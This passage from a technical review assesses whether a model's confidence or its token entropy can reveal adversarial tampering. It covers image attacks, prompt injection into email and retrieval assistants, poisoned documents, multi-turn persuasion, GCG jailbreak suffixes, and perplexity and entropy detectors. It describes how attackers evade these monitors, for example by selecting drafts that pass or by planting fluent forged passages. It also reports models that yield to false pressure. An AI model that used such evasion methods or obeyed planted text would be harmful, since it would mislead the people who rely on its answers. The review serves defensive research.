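| Basic iterative (many steps) | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative (many steps) | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Entropy scored far below 0.5 against the two iterative attacks, so the network was more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Smith and Gal suspect that many of the clean photographs are ambiguous to the network. They also point out that an attack that raises the probability of a wrong class lowers entropy as a side effect.

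An alarm for unusually *high* confidence would have scored 0.93 against the basic iterative attack, but an attacker could easily evade it by stopping once the network's confidence looked ordinary. Mutual information is harder to evade, but its weakness is that it can never exceed the entropy. If an attack makes the average prediction 99% certain of one animal, the entropy is 0.06 nats, so the mutual information can be no higher than that. Later work also did not confirm mutual information's advantage. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that measures of a model's ignorance did worse at detecting adversarial images than measures of total uncertainty or of ambiguity.

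All these attacks aim to change the answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, changed only the network's confidence, lowering it on images the network classified correctly and raising it on the others. They measured the damage by sorting predictions by confidence, computing the error rate among the most confident predictions at every possible cut-off, and averaging these rates.

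For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, that average rose from 7% to 44% after changes of at most half a percent of each pixel's range, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Random confidence would have given an average of about 24%, the network's overall error rate, so after the attack, ranking images by confidence was much worse than ranking them at random. The attacker in this test had no access to the network's parameters. An attacker with access left another classifier almost always wrong on the fifth of images where it was most confident.

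Ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks did. For an ensemble of five networks, the average error rate rose from 6% to 18% when the attacker prepared the images on networks of other designs, and to 28% when the attacker used networks of the same design. The attack also degraded dropout uncertainty and SelectiveNet, a classifier that can abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues had fooled SelectiveNet with near-copies of misclassified letters.

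The attacker needs to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess them well. A fraudster would meet this requirement for invoices because he knows which bank account is his. If a similar attack worked on text, he could also make an assistant unsure of genuine invoices that it reads correctly, until the staff who check its low-confidence answers stopped taking the low confidence seriously. A drop in confidence would then be no evidence that an answer was wrong.

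### Language models on new tasks

Early language models were poorly calibrated even without an attacker. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were badly calibrated on question answering. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that softmax confidence was a good guide on familiar kinds of question but too high on unfamiliar ones. Training a separate program to adjust the confidence helped, even when its unfamiliar training examples came from a different source than the test questions.

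In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, built at the AI company Anthropic. Larger models did better, and the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration worse. The researchers then tested whether a model could estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the fraction that were right.

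The AUROCs below measure how well this estimate separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model usually answered correctly from the rest. The right-hand column is for a version that also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
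| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's ability to rank questions carried over to new tasks to some extent, but its calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on story completion it gave low estimates to nearly everything. Training on all four tasks improved the ranking on word problems but made the model overconfident on them instead of underconfident. A model can therefore be overconfident or underconfident on an unfamiliar task, depending on what it was trained on.

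Kadavath and colleagues also varied the text given to the model alongside a question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it could answer correctly. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The model had not been trained to adjust its estimate this way, and the increase is sensible if the article is accurate. But a forged article could plausibly raise the estimate in the same way.

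Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave the model hints for word problems, and some hints contained reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The model's confidence estimates were lower with these bad hints than with good ones, although the bad hints still partly fooled it. Hints from a different problem lowered its confidence outright, so the model recognised irrelevant text better than relevant text that was wrong. The bad hints were unintentional errors by the same model, and nobody had selected them for being persuasive.

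### Recent models: hard questions, long texts and reasoning

More capable models still have this problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested models on expert-level questions and asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. All of them frequently gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for most models on the exam.

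Part of that error came from faulty questions and answers in the exam. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected them, the calibration error of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, it fell from 74% to 45%, while measured accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that were marked wrong because the answer key was faulty, but an error of 45% is still very large.

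The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises research that found overconfidence of 20 to 60 percentage points, with confidence falling more slowly than accuracy as models became less certain.

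Capability and calibration are also only loosely related. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models generally did better, but newer ones did not always. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) examined ranking rather than calibration. It tested five models on three question sets and found no systematic effect of model size or subject difficulty.

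Research mathematics questions are about as unfamiliar as a model's inputs can be. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and kept 87 after an audit. The model's stated chances of success were far too high, but it tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve. As with the digit classifier's response to random noise, the values were inflated but their order still carried some information.

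Assistants that search for their own evidence are also overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories with evidence that was either clean or buried. The models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost every answer in that range, so its confidence could barely distinguish one answer from another. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over a wider range of confidence levels.

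Long outputs also shift a model's input, because the model reads what it has already written. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the calibration error of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of a response to above 0.5 near the end. Corrections that replaced the confidence scores in each range with the accuracy observed in that range kept the error much lower through most of the response, but not at the beginning.

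Evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, and Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites an experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident while accuracy fell sharply. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that models report higher confidence because an argument becomes more consistent with itself as it gets longer. If so, an argument built on a false premise could also raise a model's confidence.

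Training can improve calibration, but some of the improvement is lost on new material. *CALIBER* (2026) trained reasoning models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This also improved calibration on general science and trivia questions, but visible errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its corrections on some languages and tested them on others. A learned method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

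### From natural shift to a deliberate attack

Natural shift, where inputs differ from the training data without tampering, usually lowers a model's accuracy more than it lowers its confidence. The model becomes overconfident, but its confidence is often still higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. A company could therefore send low-confidence cases to a person, if it checked the confidence threshold on its own data.

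The ranking survives natural shifts such as blur, a new subject or a foreign language because they do not select inputs for their effect on confidence. An attacker can select inputs this way. Suppose a low-confidence alarm catches 90% of a fraudster's emails, and he can try drafts on his own copy of the same assistant. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The 90% catch rate does not apply to the email he then sends, because he chose it for having passed.

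Planted evidence may not need such a search. The Wikipedia article raised the model's confidence because it was relevant, readable and apparently informative, and a forged notice has the same properties.

The image experiments don't settle whether confidence can reveal tampering in language models either. Their attackers could change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, whereas someone who writes to an email assistant must choose whole words and may never see the model's probabilities. Many real attackers will also try only to change what the assistant does, without considering its confidence. Their attacks could lower its confidence in a way that a more careful attacker would avoid, so a detector might catch them but still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

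## Experiments on the confidence a model states

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) measures how a model's stated confidence changes when somebody edits its input. The experiments mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), a set that invites common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a set of true-or-false questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

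The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. With the answer-only method, the model gives an answer and a percentage. With reasoning first, it thinks step by step before giving both. With the multi-step method, it gives a percentage for each step and for the final answer, and the researchers take the geometric mean of these percentages. With repeated sampling, it reasons and answers three times, and the researchers keep the most common answer and average the percentages.

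### Edits that ignore confidence

They began with attacks designed without regard to confidence. AdvGLUE, a public test set, includes film reviews that people and programs altered to make models misjudge whether the reviewer liked the film. The table shows accuracy and average stated confidence, in percent, on the original and altered reviews.

| Model and method | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: altered | Confidence: original | Confidence: altered |
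| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 100 | 86 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 100 | 87 | 94 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step | 100 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5, repeated sampling | 100 | 86 | 95 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, answer only | 62 | 42 | 74 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning first | 44 | 42 | 88 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8B, multi-step | 49 | 48 | 80 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B, repeated sampling | 52 | 52 | 75 | 70 |

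The edits lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 13 to 15 points but its confidence by only 2 to 5 points. The evidence from Llama-3-8B is more limited because the edits hardly affected its accuracy with three of the four methods. With the answer-only method, its accuracy fell by 20 points and its confidence by 3. Its largest drop in confidence, 5 points, came with no loss of accuracy.

Many individual scores changed in ways these averages don't show. With the multi-step method, 83% of Llama-3-8B's scores changed, although the average rose by only one point. These changes are little help in detecting tampering, because a detector needs tampered inputs to score consistently higher or consistently lower than clean ones.

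Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words from questions one at a time, most important first. Answers changed more and more often as words were removed. Average confidence rose and fell, but stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. At that point a model is largely guessing, so its stated confidence must depend heavily on something other than the question.

The models rarely stated a confidence below 50%, even under attack, and 95% was the most common value. Obadinma and Zhu found a similar skew towards high numbers in the percentages that Reddit users attach to phrases such as "sure" and "confident". They suggest that models copy the way people exaggerate in conversation, which may partly explain the high numbers.

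Tampering with a model's own working had somewhat more effect. The researchers took multi-step answers, replaced half of the intermediate confidence scores with random numbers and had the model finish the answers again. Final confidence fell by 10 to 20 points at most. Hiding those scores lowered it by 30 to 40 points in the most extreme cases. These edits affected only the confidence scores, so they don't show how a model would react to a false step in the argument.

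### Attacks on the stated number

Stated confidence can fall when an attacker targets it directly. Obadinma and Zhu built automated searches that try small changes to a question, such as synonyms or typos, and keep those that lower the stated confidence without changing the meaning much. Where an attack worked, confidence fell by about 20 points on average. But attacks often failed. One search that substituted, swapped and removed words lowered confidence on 43% of questions, so the average fall across all questions was only 8 points. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right.

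The multi-step method gave the lowest and best-calibrated confidence, but it was also the easiest to attack, because a score that responds more to the input is easier to manipulate.

Confidence usually fell furthest when the answer changed. When GPT-3.5 kept its answer under the answer-only method, confidence fell by an average of 0.1 to 4.4 points, depending on the attack and the questions. However, when the researchers searched only among edits that preserved the original answer, average confidence still fell by 9 points for Llama-3-8B and 5 for GPT-3.5, almost as much as without the restriction. Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier lowered the confidence of image classifiers without changing their predictions.

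Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, lowered confidence more, though a fraudster who can only send email cannot make them. In one setting, appending words chosen by an automated search lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for random words about confidence. The effect varied widely, and the average fall across all settings was 10 points for Llama-3-8B and less than 2 for GPT-3.5. Editing the system prompt's existing words had the largest effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's confidence from 92% to 52% on StrategyQA.

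All of these searches push confidence down, which would help a detector that treats low confidence as a warning. But a fraudster wants the assistant to sound sure, and another of Obadinma and Zhu's experiments suggests that he could often arrange this with a plain request. They added short phrases to questions to tell the model how confident to be. A statement of complete confidence raised GPT-3.5's multi-step average confidence from about 69% to 97%, and an instruction to be overconfident raised Llama-3-8B's answer-only average to 100%. These phrases were part of the user's own question, and a model is supposed to follow the user's instructions. But a model that obeys a planted instruction to change an account number may well obey a planted instruction to sound sure.

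Stated confidence also moved away from the confidence computed from the model's token probabilities. On StrategyQA, a search that introduced typos lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 43% to 20%, while its token-based confidence rose from 92% to 96%. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that attacks make the two measures less consistent, but their correlations support this only weakly. The correlation was already close to zero in most cases, and after the attacks it fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in five.

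None of the defences tested worked well. One used a second model to paraphrase the prompt, and another, SmoothLLM, made random character changes to several copies of the prompt and averaged the results. Both also changed the confidence on clean prompts. Paraphrasing clean StrategyQA prompts raised Llama-3-8B's answer-only confidence by 25 points, far more than any of the AdvGLUE attacks changed it. Harmless rewording would therefore set off an alarm based on changes in stated confidence. A perplexity filter and a gibberish detector each missed most of the successful attacks in eight of nine settings.

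All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest newer test, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), made surface edits to French questions and used models such as Qwen3-14B, but it took confidence from the probabilities of the answer options instead of asking the models to state it. For answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, heavy editing lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%, while average confidence stayed near 46%. The edits mostly changed answers that had been only slightly more probable than the next option. GPT-3.5's stated confidence showed a similar pattern on film reviews.

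### Why the signal helps attackers more than defenders

However, stated confidence does carry some information. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, attacked text classifiers built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by substituting words. An attacker who sees only the final label learns nothing from a substitution that doesn't change it, so Formento and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence and favoured substitutions that lowered it. On three datasets, this beat existing attacks that used only labels, so stated confidence must fall, at least on average, as the text gets closer to being misclassified.

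*Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* (Chen, Tang and Chen, 2025) reports a similar result on the same two models. Stated confidence varied considerably with the wording of the request, even when the prediction stayed the same. Combining the scores from several wordings made attacks succeed more often and with fewer queries.

These results fit with Obadinma and Zhu's because an attacker and a defender use the number differently. The attacker has the original text and can compare its score with the score of each edited version. The defender sees one version and must compare its score with those of unrelated inputs. Suppose that stated confidence on clean questions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that an edit lowers every score by 3 points. The attacker sees a fall every time. The defender's AUROC is

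$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{10\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.58,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That is barely better than guessing.

A defender who kept a trusted copy of an input could make the attacker's comparison, but could then also compare the texts directly.

### Misleading documents

Edits to wording leave the evidence in a question roughly the same, but planted evidence can introduce a contradiction, which gives a reader who notices it a reason to become less sure. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether models become less sure too. They gave models a question with one passage that supported the right answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong one. This resembles a mailbox that contains a supplier's genuine account details and two emails from a fraudster.

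For Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model of the same size, average stated confidence was about the same with and without the contradictory passages. With them, expected calibration error rose by an average of 32% for the first model and 35% for the second, and confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding irrelevant passages instead raised average confidence. If stated confidence is to reveal tampering, it should fall when contradictory passages are added but not when harmless, irrelevant ones are.

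*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a system that retrieves building regulations and answers questions from them. The attackers planted false passages among the documents, and the model rated its confidence in each answer. Of 134 answers under poisoning that the model rated 5, only 12% were right. That figure partly reflects how well the attack worked, since the passages targeted those questions. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, a more telling measure, was 0.19 on the targeted questions, so the model usually rated wrong answers higher than right ones.

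The paper suggests two reasons. The planted passages used the same authoritative language as real regulations, and the system's prompt told the model to answer from the documents it received. A model that follows this instruction may base its stated confidence on how clearly the documents support its answer, and a forger can make that support as clear as he likes. A separate program that checked answers against the cited passages had the same weakness. Without the system's retrieval defences, the program's confidence also tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.21.

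Telling a model to ignore the documents does not reliably stop it from following them. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models documents that conflicted with what they knew. On questions where certainty was low, GPT-4o followed the misleading documents less often when its confidence was higher (a correlation of about −0.73). Anthropic's Claude behaved similarly within individual conditions of the experiment. But when the instructions told Claude to rely on its own knowledge, it frequently followed the document anyway and reported high confidence.

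### Persuasion over several turns

Persuasion experiments come closest to showing that stated confidence can serve as a warning. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six models answer yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over up to four turns. After each turn, they checked the model's answer with a separate prompt. In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Confidence usually declined from turn to turn before a model changed its answer, and it stayed high when the model kept its answer.

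Other experiments measured confidence after a model had adopted the false answer, and found the opposite. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) studied communication between teams of AI agents. Its agents committed to an answer and then received a wrong one from outside. Some could check the facts fully and others only partly. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports a test in which misleading text contradicted a picture shown to the model. That test used the probabilities of the answer options, not stated confidence, so it is only a rough comparison.

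| Experiment | Answers that changed | Answers that held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues (stated, 0 to 5) | Fell gradually from about 4.2 before the change | Stayed high |
| *The Civilization Framework*, limited checking (stated, 0% to 100%) | Rose by 29 points (81 answers) | Rose by 11 points (128 answers) |
| *The Civilization Framework*, full checking (stated, 0% to 100%) | Rose by 21 points (7 answers) | Rose by 3 points (205 answers) |
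| *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (option probabilities) | Often very high for the new answer | Declined for the original answer |

The figures from *The Civilization Framework* are exploratory. With limited checking, 66 of the 81 changed answers switched to the planted value and 14 switched to the right one. When the wrong answer arrived before the same agents had committed to one of their own, their average confidence was 69% instead of 46%, while their accuracy was 34% instead of 32.5%.

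These findings are compatible if a model's confidence dips while it is changing its answer and recovers afterwards. Huang and colleagues tracked confidence in the original answer up to the change, whereas the other two experiments measured confidence in the model's final position. Feinman and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery in attacks on image classifiers.

Whether anyone can observe the dip depends on how the attack happens. A chatbot that a user pressures over several turns can report its confidence after each one, but an assistant that reads a fraudulent email along with the rest of a mailbox may never state its confidence in the old account. Even over several turns, the dip may be too brief to catch. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, made 82.5% of its changes after the first persuasive message.

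A model's confidence before persuasion starts gives only limited warning that it will give way. Huang and colleagues found that lower initial confidence was associated with a greater chance of giving way. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of how models revise their answers under peer pressure, initial confidence predicted harmful revisions with a median AUROC of only about 0.62, and simple confidence thresholds did not reliably separate harmful revisions from helpful ones.

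Asking a model to state its confidence can also make it easier to persuade. When Huang and colleagues tested this, average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. They had expected it to rise, as psychologists have found with people. GPT-4o-mini held its answers 19 percentage points less often on average. The effect depends on the model, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B became more resistant on many of the questions. A company that adds a confidence question to its assistant as a safeguard would need to check that the question has not made the assistant easier to persuade.

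Newer models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers under pressure. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abandoned 13% of its correct answers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75%. Before the pressure began, Claude had answered 97% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 had answered 88% correctly. These figures cover only the answers, so they don't show whether either model's stated confidence would have given a warning.

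### False claims compared with true ones

A drop in confidence after a false claim is evidence of tampering only if a similar true claim does not also lower confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) made this comparison by putting 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B and varying only the user's next message. The model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's next message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in stated confidence |
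| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 | −0.10 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 | −0.16 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers a wrong one | 30 | 0 | −0.17 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | −0.08 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers the right one | 15 | 65 | −0.15 |

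Confidence fell by 0.17 when the user disputed the answer and offered a false one, but it fell by 0.15 when the user offered the true one. Most of the drop therefore had nothing to do with whether the claim was false. A request to answer again, with no new information, was enough to lower confidence by 0.10. (Most of the right answers that seem to have become wrong after a true correction are errors by the program that scored the answers.)

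Qwen2.5-7B showed this general decline on all six question sets that Tran gave it, but no other family of models showed it consistently. The confidence of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose after all four main types of message. A threshold fitted to one model could therefore fail completely on another.

Tran also computed other signals from the same conversations, including sequence likelihood, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It rose slightly after false challenges. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) likewise found that among Llama-3.1-8B's replies whose internal confidence rose after persuasion, many had changed from right to wrong.

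The probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its own answer being true did separate true claims from false ones. Tran showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", a method Kadavath and colleagues had used earlier. This probability fell by 0.26 on average after a false challenge but hardly changed after a true correction. It fell by 0.85 where the false challenge had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In these cases, the model repeated the user's false answer but, when asked separately, assigned it almost no probability of being true.

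This result covers only one small model and about 30 changed answers, but it compares true claims with false ones, which makes it stronger evidence than a drop in confidence alone. The questions were trivia, so the model may have learned the right answers in training and can judge the false ones against them. No model learns a private supplier's bank account in training, so it can only find reasons to doubt a fraudster's email in the mailbox itself.

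## Experiments on token probabilities and entropy

A defender can look for signs of tampering in the token probabilities of a model's input or output. Researchers began with the input because the first automated attacks on chatbots produced prompts containing obvious gibberish.

### Surprise at the input

In 2023 researchers published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. A prompt containing such a string is a type of jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 GCG prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

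A perplexity threshold alone still made a poor filter, because some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are long because of their suffixes, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both length and perplexity, which eliminated most false alarms. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

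Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that flags any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. On five chat models, the filter stopped nearly every GCG prompt, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions. A second version, which scored each stretch of ten tokens separately, flagged 9% of ordinary instructions.

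Scoring short stretches matters because perplexity averages over the whole text. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 15. The combined perplexity is about 153 if the earlier text is a 30-token request, but only about 17 if it is a 1,000-token email.

Jain and colleagues then changed the attack to also keep perplexity low, but it was hard to achieve both goals. With a moderate weight on fluency, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the jailbreaks worked less often. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attacker. These suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter.

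Newer attack programs write readable text from the start. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on injections made of unreadable tokens but not on readable ones. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are all common in email.

Planted documents have also become harder to detect by perplexity. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) tested documents designed to stop a system from answering questions about a collection of texts, and their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for clean documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested fluent planted documents on three question sets. Perplexity separated them from clean documents with an AUROC of 0.55 on one set and 0.76 on another. On financial questions the AUROC was only 0.20, because the planted documents had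 a lower average perplexity than the genuine ones (11 against 20). A filter for high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove genuine financial documents before planted ones.

### A sustained rise in entropy

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) try to detect attacks that keep perplexity ordinary. They use the model's next-token entropy just before it reads each token in the prompt, rather than the probability of that token. They suggest that high entropy helps an attacker because, where many next words are plausible, an attack program can choose among more tokens without making the prompt sound odd.

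Their detector first runs the model over the system prompt and records the entropy at each token. The median $m$ of these values is the baseline. The spread $s$ is 1.48 times the median distance from $m$, which for bell-shaped data equals the standard deviation. The detector then reads the user's message and keeps a running total $W_t$, starting from zero:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-m}{s},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

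Here $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. Tokens with above-baseline entropy raise the total and the others lower it, but never below zero. The detector sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the baseline is 2 nats, the spread is 1 nat, the threshold is 5 and a suffix starts at the fourth token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
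| Entropy | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Running total | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The detector raises the alarm at the seventh token. The total was last zero at the third token, so the detector correctly places the start of the suffix at the fourth. No single token had high enough entropy to trigger the alarm.

The main test used 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack programs: GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. Several of these optimise for fluency. For each model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks, so that perplexity over the whole prompt would not help tell the two apart. The table gives AUROCs. For windowed perplexity, it gives the best result from five window sizes.

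| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity | Accumulated entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from accumulating the signal, and little comes from using entropy. On Llama-2-7B, accumulating the surprise at each token in the same way gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy. When the researchers used only the highest value in each prompt, surprise scored 0.78 and entropy 0.71. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

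The entropy detector has a high false-alarm rate. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. Windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%. The entropy detector did better when the harmless prompts had about three times the attacks' perplexity. With thresholds retuned for that case, it flagged 18% of the harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity flagged 99%.

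Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested the detector on that family. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, had been 0.77 to 0.85 on the main test. It fell to an average of less than 0.5, slightly below the score for windowed perplexity, so the detector lost its advantage on attacks it had not been tuned for. Part of the drop occurred because each of these test sets had far more harmless prompts than attacks, which makes a larger share of alarms false. The two methods' AUROCs remained similar.

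With that many false alarms, the detector is more useful for deciding which prompts need a closer look. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, it eliminated 34% to 42% of the calls to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier from Meta, without lowering the F1 score.

All the attacks in these tests were suffixes added to a user's own message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injections in retrieved documents to future work, and the method may not transfer easily to them. A genuine email can differ greatly in style from a system prompt, so its entropy could deviate from the baseline even without tampering.

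### Entropy at intermediate layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy inside the model. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities. The researchers also applied the model's final output step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to get a rough next-token distribution at each of eight depths.

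They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall across a prompt. One measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in a chosen direction. Another, Kendall's $\tau$, compares every pair of positions. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so $\tau=(1-5)/6=-0.67$.

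The researchers compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts. They then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which are close to matched negatives because they resemble harmful requests. For example, one is a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives average AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

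| Model | Ordinary prompts: monotonicity | Ordinary prompts: Kendall's $\tau$ | Look-alikes: monotonicity | Look-alikes: Kendall's $\tau$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

When harmful prompts were compared with the harmless look-alikes, every average AUROC fell below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.09, for Llama's monotonicity. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They present it as a way to study models, not as a finished detector, and report no false-alarm rates.

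The direction of the trend also depends on the model. Entropy fell over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma, so a defender would have to determine the direction for each model and perhaps recheck it after further training.

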